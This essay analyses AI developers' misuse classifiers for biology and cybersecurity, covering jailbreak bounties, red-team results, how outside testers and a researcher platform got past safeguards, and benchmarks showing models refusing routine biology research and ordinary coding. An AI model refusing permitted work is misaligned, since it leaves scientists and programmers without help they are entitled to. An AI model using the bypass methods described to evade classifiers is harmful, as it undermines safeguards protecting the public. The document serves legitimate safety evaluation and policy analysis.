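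For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues also replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers sample questions with their grading checklists, and raised the rewards for attacks that worked on more questions. These changes should have made the later tests more demanding, so the improvement may be larger than the difference in rates.

Cunningham and colleagues admit in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The paid attackers had made 569,000 attempts without finding one, so a clean record in such a programme doesn't rule out success by a more skilled group. The production system has a different design, but its clean record comes from about a third as many attempts.

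### What eight questions can establish

An attack that gets a model to answer six different questions about weapons is probably exploiting a general weakness, so eight questions are enough to identify serious failures. They can also show that a general method takes a long time to find, which is useful if the main concern is an amateur with limited time. They tell us much less about how much of the domain D a classifier covers.

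Imagine that the eight questions are a random sample from the domain. The chance that a jailbreak passes the test then depends on the share of the domain's questions it works on:

| Share of questions the jailbreak works on | Chance of answering at least six of eight | Chance of answering all eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 0.4% |
| 75% | 68% | 10% |
| 90% | 96% | 43% |

A jailbreak that worked on three-quarters of the domain would miss at least one of the eight questions 90% of the time. The production system's single high-risk vulnerability could therefore work on most of the domain, even though it didn't count as universal. But the attackers knew the questions and could tailor their methods to them, so an attack might do better on these questions than on the rest of the domain.

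A small test can also miss a whole topic. If the classifier failed on a topic that made up 5% of the dangerous questions, there would be a 66% chance that none of the eight test questions covered it. With 72 questions, that chance would be about 2.5%.

### Differences between companies and domains

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, in which FAR.AI attacked flagship models from four companies. The test used 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together, and counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one domain.

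| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) puts the cost for Grok's weakest domain at $24. All the costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. FAR.AI also didn't test attacks that adapt to the model's responses, so the zeros for Claude and GPT don't show that those models would resist a determined expert.

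In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies attributes such differences mainly to companies' targeted investment, for example in separate classifiers. He found that more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak. FAR.AI tested complete services, so its results can't separate the effect of classifiers from that of refusal training.

The results for successive versions of Grok suggest that a developer can strengthen one domain while leaving others exposed. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. For almost every request in chemistry and explosives, all the models recognised the harm and refused when asked plainly, so a lack of subject knowledge doesn't seem to have been the problem there.

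Biology may look safer than cyber partly because of how Timm and colleagues graded the answers. Compared with human reviewers, their automated graders missed about a third of successful jailbreaks in biology but only 11% in cyber. If those rates applied evenly, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would appear to work on about 47, short of the 54 it needed to count as universal. An equally successful attack in cyber would appear to work on about 64 and count easily. The grading doesn't easily explain the fall from ten to zero between the two versions of Grok, since the same kind of grading found the original ten.

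## Where should a biology classifier draw its line?

A classifier can resist attackers and still block harmless questions. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5, but at launch the model's biology classifier flagged questions that a schoolchild might ask. Anthropic had deliberately made the classifier broad, and narrowed it two months later.

### From a narrow block to a broad one

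Before Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that these safeguards were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that it was "no longer certain" this was enough. It worried that well-resourced groups would want help with high-risk research, and that models had become much better at real scientific tasks.

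Its main example involved adeno-associated viruses (AAVs), which gene therapies use for delivery. Anthropic gave several models unpublished AAV variants from the company Dyno Therapeutics and asked them to predict how each genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Models of Fable 5's class beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus. But Anthropic notes that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result doesn't show that the models could design a whole virus.

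Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, in an arrangement called fallback. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after launch, though Fable 5 was answering it normally by the time the article appeared. Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered any of the classifiers, which also covered cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model's abilities. That average is a poor guide to how often biologists triggered the biology classifier.

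Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the revision that followed in August. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution with detailed exceptions for benign uses, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could expect far fewer fallbacks when asking about symptoms, laboratory results or biology coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic admitted that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

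We can't tell from an 85% fall in fallbacks how accurate the new classifier is. Suppose the old one caused 1,000 biology fallbacks a day and the new one causes 150. If Anthropic wanted to block 100 of the original requests, and the new classifier still catches them all, 50 of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes. If it wanted to block only 10, and the new classifier catches those, 140 are mistakes. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier would "generally" fire on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no figure for how much of this research gets through.

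Later announcements dealt mainly with access for vetted scientists. Alongside Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic announced a programme, developed with the US government, for access to the advanced biology capabilities of Mythos 5.1, a version for approved users. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic invites life scientists to apply for access to such capabilities through its Life Sciences Verification Program. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports that Fable 5.1 still falls back to Opus 5 on dual-use requests. This is weak evidence about Fable 5.1, because the wording IntuitionLabs quotes matches Anthropic's August post about Fable 5.

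### The safety margin

Anthropic illustrates its policy with a diagram that arranges biology requests by how dangerous they are, from harmful to dual-use to clearly benign. The classifier blocks everything on the dangerous side of a single boundary. Anthropic sets that boundary past the dual-use requests, so the classifier also blocks a safety margin of requests that are very likely benign. In June, Anthropic placed the boundary far into the benign requests, which made the margin very wide. In August, it moved the boundary closer to the dual-use requests.

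A margin is useful because the classifier makes errors. If it classified every request correctly, Anthropic could put the boundary at the edge of the dual-use content, with no margin. When a classifier can't distinguish two kinds of request, the developer has to treat them alike and decide which mistake would be worse.

Suppose a classifier estimates that a request has probability p of being dangerous. Let H be the cost of answering a dangerous request and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when:

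p × H > (1 − p) × B

which is equivalent to p > B / (B + H).

As an invented example, suppose one of 10,000 biology requests is dangerous, B is 1 and H is 20,000. A request is worth blocking if its probability of being dangerous is above about 1 in 20,000. A classifier that can recognise biology but can't make distinctions within it gives every request the same probability, 1 in 10,000, so the developer should block them all.

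A better classifier might pick out 1,000 requests that look like advanced research, with a 95% chance that the dangerous one is among them. Each of these then has about a 1 in 1,050 chance of being the dangerous request, and each of the other 9,000 has a 1 in 180,000 chance, so only the research requests are now worth blocking.

| Policy | Harmless requests blocked | Chance of answering the dangerous request | Expected cost |
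|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0 | 100% | 20,000 |
| Block all biology | 9,999 | 0% | 9,999 |
| Block only research requests | About 1,000 | 5% | About 2,000 |

With the poor classifier, blocking all biology results in half the total loss of answering everything, even though all but one of the blocks are mistakes. For a less capable model, with H at 5,000, answering everything would have the lower loss. Anthropic describes a similar change with Fable 5, where the possible harm grew before the classifier could make fine distinctions. Fallback also makes a broad block easier to justify, because an answer from a weaker model inconveniences the user less than a refusal, which lowers B.

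The weakest part of this calculation is H, the harm that one answer about biology might cause. Nobody has a reliable estimate of it, and a developer that assumes a large enough value can justify blocking almost any subject.

### When medicine and weapons need the same help

Better training can't help a classifier separate a safe request from a dangerous one if both use the same words. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, so a question about growing it could come from a vaccine laboratory or from somebody planning an attack. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic uses both examples to explain why it blocks dual-use requests.

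Viral shells for gene therapy pose a slightly different problem, because the danger comes from a skill rather than a particular substance. Anthropic's AAV test involved only candidates for gene therapy, so a rule against discussing known pathogens would not have covered it. A rule against predicting how viral shells assemble would have covered it, but would also have blocked the people developing the therapies.

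Some users also have reasons to hide what they are doing. In May 2026, before the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. According to the Anthropic threat report, the applicants proposed gain-of-function research, which means changing an organism's genes to give it a new or stronger property. They wanted to find mutations that would help the virus spread and evade the immune system, engineer them into infectious copies, and select the most harmful versions in live animals.

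Anthropic accepts that similar research could lead to better vaccines and treatments. The company was suspicious partly because the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to work at a military research institute. It also notes that chikungunya circulates naturally, so a deliberate release would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary outbreak.

Anthropic's investigators linked the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer its models. The platform disguised where its traffic came from, and its developers built a system that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Claude later helped edit write-ups of the chikungunya research, which described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function instead of gains.

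Anthropic doesn't say whether the new wording defeated the classifier. Editing a description of research also gives much less help than planning the experiments. Still, the case shows how much a classifier's judgement could depend on the way scientists describe their work.

A customer of an unauthorised reseller used Opus 5 to draft another grant application in about an hour, and the classifier blocked none of the work. The applicant wanted to study orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, and identify viral genes that shut down an immune defence. They then planned to confirm that deleting one of these genes weakens the virus in mice. The classifier allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, but somebody could use the same findings to choose which genes to preserve or strengthen.

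Anthropic's classifiers also allowed most of the work in two projects on venoms and toxins, because the researchers were studying new compounds rather than known weapons. One researcher built a catalogue of venom peptides (short chains of amino acids) with the stated goal of developing painkillers and antidepressants. The catalogue covered molecules that could cause paralysis as well as ones that could relieve pain. The early research on captopril would probably have looked much like this project to a classifier.

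Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. The cases support the point about intent fairly well. They are weaker evidence of a weapons threat, because Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm, and it withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its account. In a 30-day sweep of activity associated with adversarial states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. None of the biology cases involved Fable 5, so they don't show how its broader classifier would have handled the same requests.

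### Concealed threats and routine research

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, outside researchers Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested how models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI handle this boundary with their normal safeguards in place. LatchBio, whose staff helped write the benchmark, later used problems from it to test guard models on their own.

The benchmark has 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional red-team tasks that conceal a hazard, usually in an attached file. One routine task is a request for peptides that bind to a cobra toxin, which is similar to work on antivenoms. One red-team task is a request for help producing a protein. It is written in ordinary laboratory language, and only the attached sequence shows that the protein is toxic.

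The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets a model open files and run tools. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the red-team tasks. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the red-team tasks. In most combinations, the provider's filters caused more refusals than the model did. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks sent to GPT-5.5, and the model declined another 4%.

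Wintermute and colleagues think the filters were reacting to surface wording. They point out that systems that refused more routine tasks also refused more red-team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91. This isn't strong evidence, because accurate classifiers with different thresholds would produce the same pattern.

The higher refusal rate on routine tasks is better evidence, but the benchmark's design accounts for some of the difference. The researchers chose routine tasks that often contained alarming terms such as "pathogen" and wrote the red-team tasks to avoid obvious warning signs. The results therefore show that the filters fail when the wording is misleading, but not that they block ordinary biology more often than dangerous biology in everyday traffic.

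*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) controls for wording more carefully. It has 47 sets of three prompts, and the prompts in each set frame the task the same way but range in biological risk from benign to borderline to dual-use. If a system refuses all three, it is probably reacting to something other than the risk. If it refuses only the dual-use prompt, it is responding to the difference in risk.

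Claude Opus models were the strictest in BioSecBench-Refusal on both kinds of task. They all predate Fable 5, so they came from the period when Anthropic described its biology block as narrow. Some of the refusals came from the models themselves, but the result still suggests that a classifier with a narrow policy can block a lot of legitimate research.

Asking GPT-5.5 and Grok to reason about whether a task was safe, instead of doing it, helped only a little. The models correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the red-team tasks, compared with 13% before. This small improvement is uncertain because the providers' filters stopped so many runs that few were left to judge.

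A later result suggests systems can do much better. LatchBio ran the benchmark on Grok 4.6 and found that it separated routine tasks from red-team tasks in viral engineering and gain-of-function research more reliably than the other models tested. LatchBio attributes this partly to the model's ability to recognise attempts to conceal a threat, such as removing identifying labels from the data.

### Refusals at the boundary

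SecureBio's benchmark covers simpler requests and many more models. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, had 15 experts write 542 prompts and sort them into three groups:

| Group | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance, such as evading DNA suppliers' screening | 249 | Nobody, apart from specially vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical dual-use research, such as general methods for engineering viruses | 149 | Verified scientists |
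| Related biology, including harmless questions about risky subjects | 144 | Everyone |

They gave the prompts to 52 models, ten times each, and counted whether each answer contained the information requested. The strictest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused 96.4% of the prompts in the first two groups but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. The most permissive, DeepSeek-V3.1, refused 5.6% of the high-risk prompts.

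The two most over-cautious models were Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Most of the harmless prompts they refused were about risky subjects, and few were about general biology. Anthropic places harmless requests about risky subjects in its safety margin. Its models were also more likely than other companies' models to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

A strict system doesn't have to refuse many harmless questions, however. Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July, a few weeks after the first round:

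| Model | High-risk prompts refused, first test | High-risk prompts refused, July | Harmless prompts answered, first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | 98–100% |

Gemini improved by 28 percentage points, while the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by at most about two points. None of its refusals came from a filter outside the model in the first test, but nearly all did by July. Google therefore seems to have added a filter that caught many more high-risk requests with little effect on harmless ones. GPT-5.5 and Grok became more permissive over the same period, so a single test of a deployed system can be out of date within weeks.

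Widening the safety margin also doesn't help with dangerous requests that a system fails to recognise. In the most dangerous group, one theme that SecureBio keeps anonymous accounted for 42% to 45% of the high-risk prompts that the four strictest Claude models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. Anthropic's diagram puts all requests on a single scale. If a classifier rates a dangerous subject as harmless, that subject will fall on the wrong side of almost any boundary on the scale.

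At least one other developer has used the benchmark since. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) reported that the model Beam refused 62.9% of the catastrophe prompts and 67.3% of the dual-use prompts. Ideally, a model would refuse the catastrophe prompts more often than the dual-use prompts. Beam did the opposite, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Results from BioTIER and BioSecBench-Refusal seem to conflict on how serious over-refusal is. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls it a problem for a minority of models, while Wintermute and colleagues, using BioSecBench-Refusal, found refusal rates of up to 74% on routine research. Much of the difference comes from what each benchmark counts as legitimate. Many of the routine research tasks involve virology or toxins, and SecureBio would probably put some of them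 in the dual-use group, which it thinks the general public shouldn't be able to access. Refusing those tasks could therefore count against a system on BioSecBench-Refusal but in its favour on BioTIER.

Neither set of published results includes Fable 5, so Anthropic's own tests are the only evidence for the 85% reduction. BioTIER didn't test jailbreaks, long conversations or languages other than English, and it didn't check whether the answers were accurate enough to help an attacker.

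### The researchers' complaint and Anthropic's reply

Wintermute and colleagues argue that these refusals hinder science without reliably stopping concealed threats. They took their routine tasks from published papers, so a system that refuses them applies a stricter standard than scientific journals do. They don't claim that the right refusal rate is zero, and they accept that a public chatbot needs stricter limits than a service for verified scientists.

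Anthropic replies that it knew the June classifier would frustrate biologists, but that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It says the alternative was to delay Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months while it improved the safeguards. Starting with a broad block let people in other fields use the model in the meantime.

This reply is convincing if the only options were a broad block and a delay. Anthropic could also have launched Fable 5 with the older, narrow block. It rejected that option because it judged that the model could give significant uplift to a sophisticated attacker, and the AAV result supports this judgement only indirectly. The argument also doesn't justify blocking basic questions for long, because anyone can look up what a protein is, so an answer from Fable 5 gives no uplift.

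The availability of other models also weakens the case for strictness. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone gave a substantive answer to 379 of BioTIER's 398 high-risk prompts, and the platform in the chikungunya case was already sending refused requests elsewhere. SecureBio warns that strong safeguards on a few closed models offer little practical security if people can freely use capable, permissive ones. But weaker models may give wrong or incomplete answers, so strict safeguards on a frontier model are most valuable for requests that only a frontier model can answer well. In biology, these include much of the advanced research that scientists most want help with.

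Some critics object to companies making this decision at all. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press (carried by Boston 25 News) that AI companies are having to make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. Better classifiers would leave fewer harmless requests in the safety margin, but someone would still have to decide which scientists should get help with dual-use research.

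## Where does ordinary programming end and cyber misuse begin?

Anthropic could launch Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because most users never need to ask one. It couldn't do the same for code, because programming is one of the main uses of these models. Repairing software and attacking it also both start with finding a flaw, so the same request can come from someone who maintains a program or someone who wants to break into it.

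People use AI models for so much coding that even a low error rate produces many false alarms. The probe that Google's researchers tested on Gemini wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. If a developer handles 10 million exchanges a day and 3 million of them involve code (an invented share), that rate would produce 21,000 false alarms. By comparison, Anthropic's CBRN system would block about 5,000 of the 10 million exchanges in total.

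### Four requests about a login function

Suppose a programmer asks Claude to review the function that checks passwords on a shop's website. Claude suggests clearer names and a better error message. The programmer then asks whether the function is secure. Claude finds that the function puts whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, so the database might run that text as an instruction. This is one of the oldest flaws in web software, and the usual repair is to send the text to the database separately from the command.

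Next, the programmer asks for a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the flaw is real, such as a test that gets into a practice copy of the site without a password. Developers use these tests to convince colleagues that a flaw matters and to check that a repair worked. Finally, the programmer asks for a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to enter the live website and copy its customer records.

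A classifier could fire at any of these four steps. Suppose 10,000 people ask for a review and five of them are attackers. All five attackers continue to the last step, while most of the other users stop earlier. With these invented figures, the cost of firing at each step would be:

| Step | People who ask | Harmless users blocked | Harmless users blocked per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 10,000 | 9,995 | 1,999 |
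| Flaw discovery | 2,000 | 1,995 | 399 |
| Proof of concept | 200 | 195 | 39 |
| Working exploit | 20 | 15 | 3 |

A classifier that blocks only the last step, writing the exploit, leaves nearly all users unaffected, but by then attackers know where the flaw is and have a demonstration of it. If they can write the exploit themselves, or get a weaker model to write it, the block hinders them very little.

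The best step for a classifier to block therefore depends on where attackers need the frontier model. They don't need it at any step to exploit this login function, because textbooks explain the flaw. For a subtle flaw in a web browser, turning a crash into a working exploit can take rare expertise, so blocking that step could stop most attackers.

### What Fable 5's classifiers cover

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. Only vetted cyber defenders could use Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, judged that Mythos 5 could attack small business networks with weak security once it was inside them.

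Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes cyber safeguards with the same two stages as the company's CBRN system, a linear probe followed by a language-model classifier. Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful cyber exchanges and on attacks generated by automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps, because these make widespread abuse possible.

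In a later post, Anthropic set out which requests the classifiers should block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, stealing data, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, testing a network by breaking into it, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block |
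| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing malware | Allow |

Anthropic places activities in the prohibited category because they help attackers much more than defenders. The high-risk category is harder to justify this way because security professionals do such work every day. The same work is a crime if the system's owner hasn't authorised it, and a classifier can't verify authorisation from the conversation. Anthropic plans to block high-risk requests until it has better ways of limiting access to people it trusts.

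In the login example, the review is benign and the working exploit is high-risk. Finding a flaw could fall into either dual-use category, depending on how hard the flaw is to find. Two programmers could send identical requests with different code, and only one program might contain a flaw that other models would miss. A classifier that reads only the prompt would have to find that flaw itself to distinguish the two cases, which is a good reason to classify the answer as well.

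The boundary between the two dual-use categories also moves as other models improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks would rate a jailbreak as severe if it led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would now score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. A developer that wants to block only high-uplift discoveries therefore has to keep testing what its competitors' models can find.

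Some permitted activities are almost impossible to distinguish from prohibited ones by subject alone. For example, Anthropic wants to allow people to take malware apart to see how it works but to prohibit debugging or improving it. A classifier therefore has to detect when explaining malware becomes helping to develop it.

Anthropic responded to these uncertainties with a safety margin, as in biology. It made the cyber margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model.

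Anthropic tested its safeguards on ExploitBench, where a model has to build exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. The model could therefore usually work for a while before the classifiers stopped it, even though the whole task was to write an exploit. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 made no progress on its cyber evaluations with the blocks in place, so the model probably spent most of those turns reading code and preparing.

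### The launch tests

Anthropic's best-known evidence for the safeguards is a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Participants found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. But most of that effort went into a public contest on the older Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had given similar safeguards. Its participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each working on a single task. A private contest on Fable 5 itself received only 2,000 submissions, none successful.

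Participants in these contests couldn't run highly automated attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, but real attackers may be able to do both. Anthropic acknowledges these limits and also notes that the probe on Opus 4.8 was not identical to the one on Fable 5.

UK AISI got further in less time. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that made Fable 5 answer individual questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but couldn't reliably make it complete a long one. AISI warned that these results were interim and that the time taken didn't measure the safeguards' strength, because the testers had to adapt their methods to a new kind of test.

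Another outside partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-turn requests, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreaks. This is compatible with AISI's result because AISI developed a new jailbreak, while the partner used existing ones. Developers can train a classifier against published attacks, so resistance to those attacks is weak evidence of how it will handle new ones.

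Anthropic also used a version of Opus 4.7 without refusal training as an automated attacker against several models. The attacker could rewind after a block and had up to 400 turns to get the target model to complete a short cyber task. It succeeded on 73% of tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. This large improvement may overstate how well Fable 5 would resist a different attacker, because Anthropic also used automated red-teamers to generate training data for the classifiers.

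Specialists had mixed results against Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. Trajectory Labs, a red-teaming company, found a way to exploit a flaw in Firefox, but needed five days to adapt it to the launch version of the safeguards. Another company, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying to get the model to create ransomware and failed. It found that the classifiers detected the pattern of an attack once enough of it had appeared, even without obvious keywords.

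Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, which is a much weaker claim than saying they are unbreakable. The results are broadly consistent with this expectation for long tasks, but less reassuring for single questions, where AISI succeeded within hours.

A researcher later claimed publicly to have jailbroken Fable 5. SecurityWeek reported Anthropic's reply that the classifiers are separate from the model, so getting past the model's refusals doesn't switch them off. Anthropic also said that some of the researcher's examples hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only publicly available information.

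### The complaints from programmers and security researchers

Security researchers objected within a day of the launch. In the TechCrunch report *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026), the researcher Valentina Palmiotti complained that the model "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", including a request to read a blog post. Anthropic lists news and high-level descriptions of cyber activity as benign, so if the post was of that kind, the refusal was a false positive even by the company's standards.

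Some of the criticism came from people who liked the model. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

Anthropic had expected the safeguards to frustrate some users. At launch, it wrote that it had tuned them cautiously so that it could release Fable 5 quickly, and that it aimed to reduce false positives afterwards. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defends this trade-off, arguing that the realistic alternative to falling back to Opus 4.8 about 5% of the time was using Opus all the time.

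That argument works well for the average user. It is less helpful to a security researcher, whose requests may nearly all fall back, and to a programmer who gives the model long tasks. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless exchange in a thousand, and that its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a task of n exchanges is then:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1% in a conversation of 10 exchanges, 9.5% in a programming task of 100, and 39% in one of 500. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a program that triggers the classifier once may do so repeatedly, but longer tasks still create more opportunities for a false flag.

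Coding tests provide some evidence of this problem. Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. According to a vendor's blog (Digital Applied, 2026), the system card reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench hit a safety block and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. The tasks aren't a random sample of everyday programming, so this figure isn't a reliable estimate of how often an ordinary programmer would be blocked.

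### The June suspension

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

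The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation in the American use of export controls to restrict access to frontier models. Quartz (2026) reports that the US government had helped test the models before their launch.

Researchers at Amazon reported a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

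Anthropic therefore argued that the jailbreak had unlocked only work in the safety margin, which the classifiers block even though it is probably harmless. It warned that applying the same standard to every company, and recalling models over findings this narrow, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The argument about the safety margin is strong if Anthropic's tests are right, because a jailbroken model gives an attacker no uplift by finding flaws that a weaker public model can also find. However, Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so the public account of the finding comes almost entirely from Anthropic, whose product was at stake.

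The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the government had already approved the return of Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for some US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier stops other attacks. An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may contain some information, but not enough detail to help an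 attacker.

The company also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says the behaviour the classifier was built to stop was ordinary defensive work that weaker models could already do, so programmers were interrupted more often for what seems to have been a small gain in security. The gain would be larger if the technique that elicited this behaviour could also have uncovered flaws that only Fable 5 can find, but Anthropic says it exposed no such capability.

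### Allowing more flaw discovery in September

Anthropic loosened its classifiers when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, they now allow users to look for flaws in source code, the readable text that programmers write, but still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, the machine instructions that a computer runs.

Anthropic reasons that the owner of a program normally has its source code, while an attacker often has only the compiled version. The classifier can detect from the conversation which version the user has, but it can't observe the user's intent or authorisation in the same way. This is only a rough guide, because attackers can also read the source code of open-source software, and a hospital checking a program it has bought may have only the compiled version.

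Anthropic's capability tests give another reason to allow more flaw discovery. The first test below measured how often models looking for flaws in open-source software caused at least a memory-safety crash, a sign that a program has mishandled its memory. In the second, models started from known crashes in Firefox and tried to write a complete exploit, with some of the browser's usual defences removed.

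| Model | Found a crash | Wrote a complete Firefox exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | 8.8% |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 88.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 98.0% |

By September, Opus 5 was already generally available and could find crashes about as often as Mythos 5.1, but it wrote complete exploits only about half as often. Blocking discovery on Fable 5.1 would therefore have denied attackers little they couldn't get from Opus 5, whereas blocking exploits still withheld more exploit-writing ability than Opus 5 offered. The crash test may not reflect the hardest flaws, which Mythos 5.1 could still be better at finding.

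Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 was more capable. It reports that Fable 5.1 blocks far less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, but still more than Opus 5. The first-stage probe may have changed too. Anthropic wrote in June that the probe escalated "suspicious" traffic, and in September that it escalated traffic related to cybersecurity. If the design did change, the probe now works more like OpenAI's topic filter for biology.

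OpenAI also withholds its strongest cyber capabilities from general users. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, its Critical-rated model, refuses advanced cyber requests.

Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI security, then checked whether the more permissive rules for Fable 5.1 had made exploits easier to get. Using 24 files of code with known flaws, its automated attacker got the model to identify the flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them. The new policy allows both, but the attacker never obtained a working exploit. In a separate test of 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, it got useful answers to only two, both dual-use.

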